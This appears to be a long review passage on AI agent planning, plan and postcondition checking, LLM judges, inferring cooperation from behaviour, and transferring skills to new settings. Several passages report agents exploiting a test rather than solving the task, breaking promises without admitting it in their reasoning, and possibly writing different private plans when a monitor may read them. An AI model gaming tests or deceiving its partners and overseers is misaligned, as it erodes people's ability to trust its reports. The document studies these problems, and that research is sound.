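Aghzal and colleagues then compared plans that gpt-5-nano wrote in plain language with plans it wrote in PDDL, a notation for specifying each action's preconditions and effects. A language model matched the plans against the reference plans.

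| | Reference plans | PDDL | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per plan | 3.04 | 4.39 | 5.51 |
| Low-level actions per task | 7.08 | 8.89 | 11.94 |
| Reference steps with an exact match | | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Reference steps split into several | | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Generated steps with no counterpart | | 15.4% | 29.4% |

The agent did nearly as well with the PDDL plans as with the reference plans, and worse with the plain-language ones. The plain-language plans often included guesses about what was on the page, such as a filter that might not exist.

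One round of replanning substantially raised the success rate, even though the new plans matched the reference plans less closely. For PDDL plans, the share of reference steps missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This may be partly because the instructions told the model to leave out steps it had already completed, though the share didn't rise for plain-language plans. Resemblance to an expert's plan is therefore a poor test of a plan made halfway through a task. Some of the improvement in success rate may have come from having a second attempt rather than a better plan, since the comparison doesn't separate the two.

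All the success rates depend on the judge. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand and agreed with 41 of 50 on postconditions and 43 of 50 on whole tasks. If the 14% of whole-task verdicts they disagreed with were all false passes, the true success rate with the reference plans would be about 22% instead of 36.4%, and if they were all false failures, it would be about 50%. The errors probably partly cancel, but the published agreement rates don't show which kind was more common.

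### Stronger models and checkable answers

Aghzal and colleagues tested small, cheap models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and found that rapid gains were continuing on tasks with checkable answers.

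The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But an error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon would become about 4 or 23 hours. Equal ratios of hours also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

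METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a long horizon doesn't measure how often an agent will click the right button on a shop's website. It does suggest that gpt-5-nano's execution errors are not a lasting limit. Progress is less clear where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers and developers can train models on the results. A program can't verify a goal like "be considerate to the other agent" the way it can verify that tests pass.

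Even an automatic test can pass when the goal hasn't been achieved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited the test instead of solving the task.

### Events between the steps

A check of the final state also misses what happened on the way. Suppose a robot must never enter a construction area, but its plan contains the single command "go to the laboratory" and the only route runs through that area. A safety monitor that checks the plan would not flag the command, and a postcondition check would confirm only that the robot is in the laboratory.

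*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by expanding each command into the events it can produce. The designer supplies a map and an *action contract*, which lists the movements each command may cause. For example, "go to the laboratory" becomes "enter the construction area, enter the laboratory". The monitor then applies the same rule to this longer *trace*, or sequence of events.

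To cover every permitted route, the program searches combinations of the robot's location, the monitor's state and the command in progress. With 100 locations, two monitor states and a plan of three commands, there are at most 100 × 2 × 4 = 800 combinations, because a finished plan counts as a fourth stage. If no combination breaks the rule, the program certifies the plan. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule, or a safe route if the designer can make the robot follow one.

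In 12 test cases with a planted hazard, the monitor accepted every original plan and rejected every expanded version. It also gave the right verdict on 16 controls. Das and colleagues then tried plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, with safety rules from another system, RoboGuard. Of 14 cases, two contained a hidden hazard, two had a hazard already visible in the plan, and five were safe. The other five produced no verdict because the two systems used different formats for the "inspect" command. A designer should treat a missing verdict as a failure, since the monitor can't check a command it can't read.

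Checking only the route the robot is likely to take isn't always enough. In one case, two routes were equally short but only one was safe, so the plan's safety depended on which one the robot took. For a rule that simply forbids an area, the longer method finds detours no better than deleting the area from the map and searching for the shortest path, which gave the same result in all 90 comparisons. The longer method is useful for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as "enter the area only after visiting the checkpoint", because deleting the area would also rule out the permitted visits.

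All these tests ran on computer maps, without a physical robot. The certificate is reliable only if the map and the contract are accurate. If somebody blocks a corridor, or the navigation software takes a route that the contract omits, a certified plan can still lead the robot through the construction area. Like the tests of whether a plan has a refinement, this analysis takes place before the robot moves. The designer can also run the monitor on the robot's recorded positions to check what it actually did. For a handover, the trace should include events that affect the colleague, such as the robot entering the colleague's workspace.

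### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. A checker examines each step and passes all successes and 20% of failures. The run stops if any step fails its check.

A step passes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so all five pass in 0.92⁵, or 65.9%, of runs. All five really succeed in only 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. The share of passed runs that contain a failed step is therefore

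1 − 0.590 / 0.659 = 0.104,

or about one in ten. Without a checker, 41% of runs would contain a failed step, so even this imperfect checker helps a lot. But its errors add up in longer plans. With 20 steps, 36% of the runs that pass every check contain a failure.

Retrying doesn't improve this. If the robot repeats each step until the checker passes it, every run eventually finishes. Because more runs finish, the number that finish with a failed step the checker missed rises from 6.9 to 10.4 in every hundred.

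False alarms waste a lot of successful work without making the checker more trustworthy. If the checker also rejects 10% of successes, only 39.4% of runs pass all five checks, and 11.5% of those contain a failure. A single agreement rate, such as 41 out of 50, therefore isn't enough to predict how an agent will perform. The designer needs to know separately how often the checker passes failures and how often it rejects successes.

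A separate test of the original goal can catch much of what the step checks miss. Suppose any failed step ruins the result, and the final test also passes 20% of bad results, but its errors are independent of the step checks' errors. Then only about 2.3% of the runs that pass every step check and the final test are bad.

### When the planner also does the judging

That calculation assumes that errors in acting and judging are independent, which is doubtful if the same model does both. A model that mistakes the "Safety" button for the safety department may repeat the error when it judges the resulting page.

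Suppose half of an agent's failures come from misreading the page, and a judge built on the same model passes 90% of those. If it passes 20% of the others, it passes 55% of failures overall. All five steps now pass in 79.4% of runs instead of 65.9%, although the agent is no better than before. About one in four passed runs contains a failed step.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each passed 20% of failed runs and their mistakes were independent, both would pass only 4% of failed runs. The share of failures among passed runs would then fall from 10.4% with one judge to 2.2% with two. It would stay at 10.4% if the second judge always made the same mistakes as the first.

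In the web study, gpt-5-nano judged the runs of all three models, including its own. It had the highest success rate on the reference plans, at 36.4%, compared with 29.2% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 17.3% for gemini-flash-2.5. It may have been the best of the three at these tasks, but a judge that shared the agent's misreadings would also favor it. In one version of the agent, the judge also read the agent's stated reason for each action, which could make a wrong click look sensible.

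A designer can test a judge by collecting real failures from the agent, labelling them by hand, and counting how many the judge passes. Failures planted by a person or taken from a different agent may make the judge look better than it is, because they leave out the mistakes that the agent and judge share. Where a postcondition has a simple physical or digital sign, a sensor or a few lines of code can replace the judge. For example, a force sensor in the gripper can detect the colleague's pull on the bolt without relying on the model that planned the handover.

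## Judging from behaviour whether agents are cooperating

A program can use a robot's position to check whether it has reached the door, and a force sensor can confirm that its colleague has gripped the bolt. No sensor can confirm that the robot was cooperating, because "cooperate" describes how the robot chose its moves, and different ways of choosing can produce the same moves. A robot that stops at a narrow gap may be letting its colleague through, avoiding a collision that would delay it, or recalculating its route.

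The result doesn't show whether the robot was cooperating either. If the colleague ends up with the bolt, the robot may have brought it on purpose or just left it on the bench on the way to its charger. The handover may also fail even though the robot did its part, because the colleague looked away.

### Working backwards from moves to goals

*Inverse planning* infers an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its observed actions likely. An observer can do this in three steps:

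1. Build a planner for each candidate goal, and record the probability it gives to each action in each state.
2. For each goal, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took.
3. Multiply each product by the prior probability of that goal, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

The last step is Bayes' rule. With cooperation and competition as the only candidates,

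P(coop | moves) = P(coop) P(moves | coop) / [P(coop) P(moves | coop) + P(comp) P(moves | comp)].

Suppose the observer starts with even odds that Yellow is cooperating or competing, and Yellow makes a move that has probability 0.6 under the cooperative planner and 0.2 under the competitive one. The probability that Yellow is cooperating rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. A second move with the same probabilities raises it to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 90%.

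If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, one move raises the observer's estimate only to 54.5%, and it takes 13 such moves to pass 90%. The starting odds also matter. An observer who initially expects only one partner in ten to cooperate would reach 25% after the first of the more informative moves and 50% after the second.

### When joint success is evidence

The same calculation works for outcomes. In a coordination game, self-interested players also gain by settling on one plan. Suppose both players reach their goals in 90% of rounds when the pair is cooperating and in 75% when the pair is self-interested. One joint success then raises the probability of cooperation only from 50% to 54.5%, so it is very weak evidence of cooperation.

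In a social dilemma, self-interested players race for the middle and usually only one scores. If both players in such pairs reach their goals in just 5% of rounds, seeing both succeed raises the probability that a pair is cooperating to about 95%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues go further and treat joint success as consistent only with cooperation, but self-interested players who sometimes make mistakes can also both succeed by luck.

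An observer should judge whether a player is cooperating from that player's own moves, because a joint failure is weak evidence about either player alone. If Blue takes the long route and Yellow races to the middle, only Yellow scores, although Blue was the one cooperating.

### Inferring who is on whose team

With three or more agents, the observer must also work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built the candidate teams from three operations:

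- *Joint planning* works like the group-utility planner, but covers only the players on one team and counts them equally.
- *Best response* finds the policy that earns one player the most, given how everyone else behaves.
- *Replacement* takes players whose policies are already known and makes them part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players.

To model A playing against an alliance of B and C, the program first replaces A with a simple policy and plans jointly for B and C. It then assumes B and C follow that joint plan and finds A's best response. Each possible grouping of the agents predicts moves, so the observer can use Bayes' rule to infer from the actual moves how likely each grouping is.

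The test was a game on a grid with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two must enter its square at the same moment. The first catch ends the game.

In the experiment, 37 people watched nine scenes and rated, at three points in each, whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. The model's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.90. A single move was often enough to reveal the teams. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag until C went for a hare at the last minute, which overturned the earlier inference that they were cooperating.

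The model also predicted people's guesses about the hunters' next moves, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation was only 0.38 for a version without joint planning, so modelling the hunters as a team helped to explain what people expected.

However, the model could agree with people and still be wrong, since both could make the same mistake. The scenes also contained an easy clue, because hunters on the same team had to converge on the same square. Shum and colleagues suggest testing with doors and blocked paths, where this clue would no longer work. They also note that the computation scales poorly with group size.

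### How the inference can go wrong

Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the candidate goals add up to 100%, even if the true goal isn't one of them. Suppose a robot makes a move that has probability 0.05 under cooperation and 0.01 under competition. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer concludes that the robot is cooperating with 83% probability, although the move was unlikely under both. A robot choosing at random among five moves would have made it with probability 0.2. If the observer adds random movement as a third candidate, equally likely beforehand, the probability of cooperation drops to 19%. The designer should therefore check that at least one candidate makes the observed moves reasonably likely.

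The observer also has to make an assumption about how well the agent plans. Suppose there are two routes, and the long one is worth 1 point more than the short one to a cooperator and 1 point less to a competitor. Under the softmax formula with β = 4, seeing the agent take the long route raises the probability that it is cooperating from 50% to 98%. With β = 1, which assumes a more error-prone agent, the probability rises only to 73%. An observer who overestimates how carefully the agent plans will be too sure of its goal.

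People don't all plan the same way either. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Shum asked 20 people to choose moves for every player in seven positions from a game of tag. In one position, they split equally among three moves. A model in which the other players move at random failed to predict one of these moves, and a model with one more level of reasoning failed to predict a different one. An observer who used only one of these models would misread some of the players.

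Language models may fit the assumption even less well. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, fetch a key and unlock a door on a grid. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates from an agent's actions how much it values each state. The estimated values predicted 45.2% of the model's actions in a separate test set, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves. The method worked substantially better on the actions of an optimal planner, so it alone doesn't explain the low figure. But the method looked only one step ahead, and a fuller model of planning might predict more.

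Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. An observer who assumed that agents act on what they know might wrongly conclude that reaching the door was not the model's goal.

Finally, the agent may be trying to mislead the observer. A competitor who knows that two cooperative-looking moves will raise the observer's estimate to 90% can make those moves while they don't put it at a disadvantage, then take the reward at the end. The observer can add "a competitor pretending to cooperate" to the candidates, but it can't distinguish this candidate from a real cooperator by their early moves. It has to wait until cooperating would put a pretender at a disadvantage.

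### Situations that separate the candidates

Sometimes several explanations fit everything the agent has done so far, and more observations of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Suppose a robot always steps to the right when its colleague approaches in a corridor. Its goal may be to help the colleague or to avoid collisions, or it may have a fixed habit of keeping right. The table shows what each explanation predicts in other situations.

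| Situation | Wants to help | Avoids collisions | Keeps right by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague wants to pass | Steps right | Steps right | Steps right |
| Colleague wants to hand over a parcel | Stops and takes it | Steps right | Steps right |
| Colleague drops a tool behind the robot | Turns back | Drives on | Drives on |
| Corridor is empty | Drives down the middle | Drives down the middle | Keeps right |

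Even a hundred observations of the first situation would not rule out any of the three explanations. The situation with the parcel distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, and the one with the empty corridor distinguishes the habit from the other two. A designer can find useful tests by running the candidate planners in simulation and choosing situations where their predictions differ most. If one candidate predicts a response with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, an observer who starts at even odds will be 95% confident in one of them after a single test.

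The problem also arises in repeated games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) defines an agent's "behavioural intention" as the rule that turns the history of play into its next action, without claiming that the agent has real intentions. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically as long as their partner cooperates. The partner can tell them apart by competing once, but this will make a tit-for-tat player retaliate. An agent that doesn't retaliate but plans to compete in the last round will look like one that always cooperates until it believes that round has come.

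### Stated plans in decision tasks

Agents built on language models often write down what they plan to do. If their actions reliably matched these plans, a designer could read the plans instead of inferring them from the agents' behaviour.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with small and medium-sized Gemma 2 models, which had to find the most rewarding of several buttons. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when it was correct, they chose the best button they had tried so far 64% of the time instead of exploring. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap between reasoning and action.

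More recent models show a similar gap on a longer task. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explained every weekly order in writing. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy signs. In their explanations, they named 84–88% of these problems, usually within a week.

The researchers scored the models' orders on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores all the signs and 1 matches a planner that sees the same signs and knows the exact probabilities behind them. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. In the scenarios with lasting port congestion, stock still ran out in 34–43% of the troubled weeks that the models had diagnosed correctly, partly because those weeks were so bad. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in such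 weeks, but they seem to have lost money by overpaying for protection. Even after a correct diagnosis, the models did too little in some cases and too much in others.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models each write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. The models could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program tested whether they carried out all the checkable steps in order, ignoring extra actions. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for one model on software repairs to 68% for another on web tasks. Longer plans were followed less often. In a simulated household, 37–50% of plans with four or five steps passed, compared with 5–21% of those with six or seven.

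Agents sometimes succeeded without following their plan. In the household tasks, one model kept to its plan in 27% of runs but succeeded in 48%, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without following the plan. It's also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who checked 100 runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program's results matched theirs about as well.

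Agents can be much more consistent when they only have to turn a stated attitude into a single choice, rather than keep to a plan over many steps as the household agents had to. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned attitudes to language-model agents and recorded their opening proposals. "Fair" agents proposed a fair split in 94% of games, "greedy" agents a greedy one in 99.7%, and "selfless" agents a generous one in 82%.

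### Promises in social dilemmas

A promise to cooperate adds another difficulty in games with payoffs, where an agent may gain by breaking it. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents sometimes promised edits that never appeared in the merged code, but they had no obvious reason to mislead their partners.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six one-round games, then let them act privately. The models broke 56.6% of the promises. They had been told to maximise their own payoff and hadn't chosen the promises themselves, so that rate doesn't show how often they would abandon their own plans.

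Breaking a promise also wasn't always bad for the group. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who promised to stay at home can go to a nearly empty bar without spoiling it for anyone. When the models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 73% of the time if it wouldn't harm the group and 38% of the time if it would. For most models, the reasoning behind a broken promise usually didn't mention that a promise was being broken, so a monitor that searches for admissions of dishonesty would miss many cases.

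A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents make their own promises. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. They broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

One of the games shows why honesty and cooperation need separate measurements. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But each diner gets a higher payoff by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order.

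| Group | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-4-Maverick agents | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 together, by round four | Expensive | Expensive | 0% | 2.00 |

The Llama agents broke nearly every announcement and still cooperated, while the mixed group of Claude and GPT agents became completely honest about not cooperating. Trusting announcements could also hurt an agent's results. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it tended to order cheap after they announced cheap, but they then ordered expensive. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 per round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

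Private plans were often more informative than the announcements. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already written over 90% of the breaks into their private plans. But when GPT-5.2 agents had to decide who would volunteer for a job that lowered the volunteer's own payoff, only 4.5% of the breaks appeared in the plans. The agents knew that the other players wouldn't see these plans, and an agent that expects its partner or a monitor to read its plan may write something different.

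Apologies were an equally uneven guide to whether agents would cooperate. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents using the same model how a supposed previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then had them play one more round. In some trials, the first agent was told it had exploited a cooperative partner, and it gave "repair trust" as the reason for its decision about apologising. Both agents then cooperated in about 74% of these trials with Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 23% with Mistral Large 3.

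In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. Taking points should be harder to fake than words, but it was a good sign of later cooperation only for some models. After taking points from a partner it had supposedly exploited, GPT-5.5 cooperated in all 29 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 8, compared with 18 of 30 for Mistral and 5 of 14 for Claude. Mistral also took points after rounds in which neither agent had cooperated, and then cooperated in only 9 of 30 cases.

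Some mismatches may be misunderstandings. In one exchange, a Claude agent proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing option A, which was the uncooperative option, and both then chose it. The agent kept its word, so comparing its promises with its actions would have shown no problem, but the pair still got the worse result.

A designer can treat a promise as one more observation and apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose an agent promises to cooperate in 95% of the rounds where it goes on to cooperate and in 90% of the rounds where it doesn't. Hearing the promise raises the probability of cooperation from 50% to only 51%. The designer can learn more from a promise that the agent nearly always breaks. The Llama agents had only two dishes to choose from, so anyone who expected them to order the one they hadn't announced would have been right 98% of the time.

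These rates have to come from the same agent in the same game, and they can change quickly. In a group of five Claude agents splitting the bill, every agent acted against its announcement in the first round, but only 6% of announcements were false in the second round.

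## Reusing plans and skills in new scenarios

Two robots, Blue and Yellow, work on a small grid with one pad at the top and one at the bottom. If they stand on different pads at the same time, each earns 10 points. A robot loses 1 point for each move it makes. After some practice, Blue always walks three cells up to the top pad while Yellow walks three cells down to the bottom one, and each finishes with 7 points.

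A new layout, a new partner or new payoffs can each break this arrangement, but the repair is at a different level each time.

| What is new | What goes wrong | What Blue must change | What Blue can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: both pads move two cells to the right | Three steps up lead to an empty cell | The moves | The abstract plan, "Blue takes the top pad and Yellow the bottom one" |
| Partner: Green, who always goes to the top pad, replaces Yellow | Both robots head for the same pad, and nobody scores | The abstract plan, so that Blue takes the bottom pad | The skill of walking to a pad |
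| Payoffs: Yellow no longer earns anything from the pads | Yellow stays away, and Blue loses 3 points walking to the top pad | The goal, because Blue can't achieve this one alone | The plan and the skill, for partners who want the points |

Some changes affect more than one level. For example, if a wall cuts off the bottom pad, no set of moves can carry out the abstract plan. A designer who changes the layout, the partner and the payoffs all at once won't know which part of the agent to repair if the score is low, so it's better to test each change separately first.

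### Skills that work in only one place

Suppose Blue's policy is a table with an action for each cell, such as "in column 3, row 5, move up". If the pads move, Blue will follow the table to the wrong place, and in a larger building the table may have no entry for Blue's cell. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) makes the same point with the example of unlocking a door. The skill doesn't depend on the colour of the door or the shape of the key, but an agent that learned it from the states of one task can't readily use it in a task with different states.

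In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto (2007) proposed describing skills relative to the agent. A *problem-space* description of a situation is specific to the task, like a list of the cells on one floor. An *agent-space* description uses features that have the same meaning in every task, such as what the agent's sensors detect around it. An agent can reuse an option it learned in agent-space in any later task with the same agent-space, even if the problem-space is different.

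An agent-space description for Blue might be "the pad is three cells above me". On a 10-by-10 grid, Blue and a pad can occupy 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of cells, but the pad can be in only 19 × 19 = 361 positions relative to Blue. Blue therefore has much less to learn, and what it learns still applies when the pads move.

In Konidaris and Barto's experiments, agents reused such options in later tasks and did best when they also had options learned in problem-space. That makes sense because a skill based on relative position can take Blue to any pad it detects, but the right pad may depend on the building.

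The remedy works only if the description includes everything the skill needs. "Three cells above me" leaves out walls, so Blue may walk into one. Adding nearby walls to the description would fix this, but Blue could still enter a dead end beyond the range of its sensors. The features must also mean the same thing in the new scenario. If Blue has learned to find doors by the red light above them, it will look for doors in the wrong places in a building where red lights mark fire extinguishers.

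Vereecken and colleagues give an example of a description that omits something important. Two different states look the same to the agent, but the same action earns a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. The agent's previous move determines which state it is in. An agent that uses only the current description can't predict the reward, however long it trains. It has to remember its last move or use a more detailed description.

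Their own method describes each situation by predicting outcomes that mean the same thing in every task. Skills learned this way from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks. The researchers point out that an agent can transfer a policy directly only to abstract states that the old and new tasks share. They did this work between 2018 and 2021, so it doesn't reflect more recent learning methods.

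A planner's symbols can also be reused in new tasks. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris had an agent learn symbols and operators from its own point of view, then add facts specific to each task. They proved that the two together contain enough information for planning. In two domains, reusing the symbols and operators reduced the experience the agent needed in a new task.

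### What two partners can take to a new game

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' planner, partners use a weight w and habits to choose between equally good plans. The weight carries over to a new grid, but the habits don't.

The weight, which sets how much each player counts, is an input to the planner. It doesn't refer to any cell, so the planner can use it on any grid if it has that grid's rules and utilities. Suppose Blue and Yellow have settled on w = 0.6 in Blue's favour and move to a new grid, where one of them must make a detour and score 6 while the other scores 9. The plan in which Yellow makes the detour has a group value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8, and the other plan has 7.2. If we treat each plan as a single choice, as before, each player picks the first plan with probability 0.92, and they choose the same plan on their first attempt 85% of the time. With w = 0.5, they would do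 so only half the time.

Habits apply only to particular cells. Even if Blue and Yellow always went clockwise around one ring-shaped corridor, they have no habit for the cells of another and start there at 50:50 again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that habits based on features can carry over if the two places share those features. For example, "keep to the right of an oncoming robot" works in any corridor.

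However, reusing the weight also carries over any unfair bargain, so Yellow will keep making the detours in each new building. Reusing the weight can also do harm when the partner changes. If Blue uses 0.6 in its own favour and Green has learned to do the same for itself, they match only 15% of the time on the new grid. Blue would do better to return to 0.5 with a new partner.

The 2016 experiments don't show how well people or agents transfer these bargains, because each pair played only one game. The researchers were still studying new environments when they published.

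### One plan for a whole class of problems

A *generalised plan* solves many problems of the same kind. "Move each box in turn until none are left" works for three boxes or three hundred, whereas a list of moves works for only one arrangement.

*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Cui, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write the abstractions behind such plans. The paper's notation describes a situation with yes-or-no facts and counters. The abstract plan uses only whether each counter is zero or positive, and whether an action raises or lowers it.

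In one domain, a robot with two grippers has to take balls to their target rooms. GPT-5.2 wrote an abstraction with a single counter, N, for the balls not yet in their target rooms. Three facts record whether the robot is carrying a ball, whether it is in a room with a ball to collect, and whether it is in the target room of a ball it carries. A plan can then be a loop: go to a ball, pick it up, go to its target room, drop it, and repeat until N is zero.

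A program checked each abstraction on training problems in four stages:

1. It looked for a plan that solves the abstract problem.
2. It ran that plan on an abstract version of each training problem.
3. It tested *refinability* by looking for a real action to match each abstract one, and checking that the result agreed with the abstract plan's prediction.
4. It tested *goal reachability*. If the refined plan missed the real goal, the program worked backwards to find the step after which the goal was no longer reachable in the moves remaining.

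If an abstraction failed a check, the program reported the error to the model, which could try again up to ten times. Each model had four training problems per domain. The table shows the percentage of the ten held-out problems that the abstractions solved, averaged over four runs.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 with checks | GPT-5.2 without | Gemini 3 Pro with checks | Gemini 3 Pro without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
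| Delivering newspapers | 100 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Stacking items by weight | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferrying cars | 100 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Moving balls with grippers | 85 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Carrying passengers in lifts | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tightening nuts along a corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiking through a forest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3 solved nothing without the checks, and averaged 23% and 7% with them. The checks clearly helped, but some of the gain may have come from extra attempts, since the models without checks had only one. For GPT-5.2, the first check found about three errors per run and the refinability check found between one and two. The goal-reachability check never found any, but the theory still requires it because a plan can have a refinement that doesn't reach the goal.

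The held-out problems were new but no larger than the training problems, since problems in both sets had 10 to 30 objects. Passing the checks also guarantees success only on the problems checked, so an abstraction could pass on every training problem and still fail on a new one.

All four models scored zero in the last two domains, and Cui and colleagues trace much of this to the notation. In the corridor domain, GPT-5.2 proposed a sensible abstract action, "walk to a spanner", which can take several steps, but the system allowed each abstract action to stand for only one primitive action. The model also often treated one-way links in the corridor as two-way, a mistake that a newer model might avoid. In the forest, a good plan needs the distance to the goal, which no model can express in this notation.

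### From three objects to ten thousand

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, tested their system, BISON, on larger problems. BISON uses the same demonstrations to learn a high-level policy made of rules and a low-level policy that is a small neural network.

BISON finds the rules by working backwards from the goal. Suppose a demonstration ends with a robot placing a cup on a shelf. Just before that, the robot had to be holding the cup and standing at the shelf. BISON replaces the cup and the shelf with variables to get a general rule: if the robot is holding an object and is at the object's target, it places the object there. Another rule covers the step before, when the robot is holding an object but is somewhere else, and tells it to go to the target. The rules don't specify particular objects or how many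 there are, so they can apply to any problem of the same kind.

BISON learned from demonstrations with three objects and was then tested on problems with one to ten. It succeeded 79% of the time on average across eight simulated environments, ranging from 54% to 99%. Two larger models that work directly from images and text solved none of the problems, but unlike the other methods, they did not receive the objects' positions. The method that came closest to BISON worked out a new high-level policy for each problem and replanned when it got stuck, but it could not handle the environments where some facts were unknown at the start. The averages include problems with three objects or fewer, so they understate the difficulty of the larger ones.

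The high-level rules alone solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute, but that test did not include the robot's movements. According to Chen and colleagues, failures often occurred because the low level encountered situations unlike those in its demonstrations. Small errors matter more as the number of objects grows. A robot that handles each object correctly 97% of the time would complete 91% of problems with three objects but only 74% with ten. With 10,000 objects, even a robot that is 99.9% reliable on each object would succeed only about once in 22,000 attempts.

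Chen and colleagues proved that their method can learn high-level rules for any number of objects if the parts of the goal can be achieved in any order and a policy of limited size is enough for each part. Sorting cups onto shelves usually meets the first condition, but joint work may not, for example if two robots have to finish one job before there is space for the next. The proof also does not cover whether the low level can carry out the rules.

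### Training in many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on new layouts and with new partners at the same time. One of its games is much like the task with two pads. Two agents score only when they stand on different green squares, and each move carries a penalty.

The researchers compared three training methods. In ordinary self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself on one layout. Fictitious co-play (FCP) also uses one layout but trains the agent with a varied population of partners. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC) uses self-play but changes the layout every time. To test each method with unfamiliar partners, the researchers paired agents that had trained separately from different random starting points.

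Agents trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners even on the layout they had practised, because separately trained agents had settled on different conventions. FCP could adapt to an unfamiliar partner on its training layout but failed when the layout changed. CEC had never seen the layout the others trained on, but it scored 0.931 there, compared with 0.955 for a player that always responded perfectly. On 100 other new layouts, CEC scored 0.966.

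The larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. It added E3T to the comparison, a leading method that trains on one kitchen with a partner that sometimes moves at random. Each method trained for 3 billion steps. On 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time, while CEC still scored. CEC also beat both methods when paired with unfamiliar AI partners on the five standard kitchens, even though it had not trained on those kitchens and they had.

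Training CEC for another 100 million steps on a single kitchen improved its results there but worsened them on the 100 new kitchens. A designer who fine-tunes an agent for one customer's building should therefore keep the general version for the next customer.

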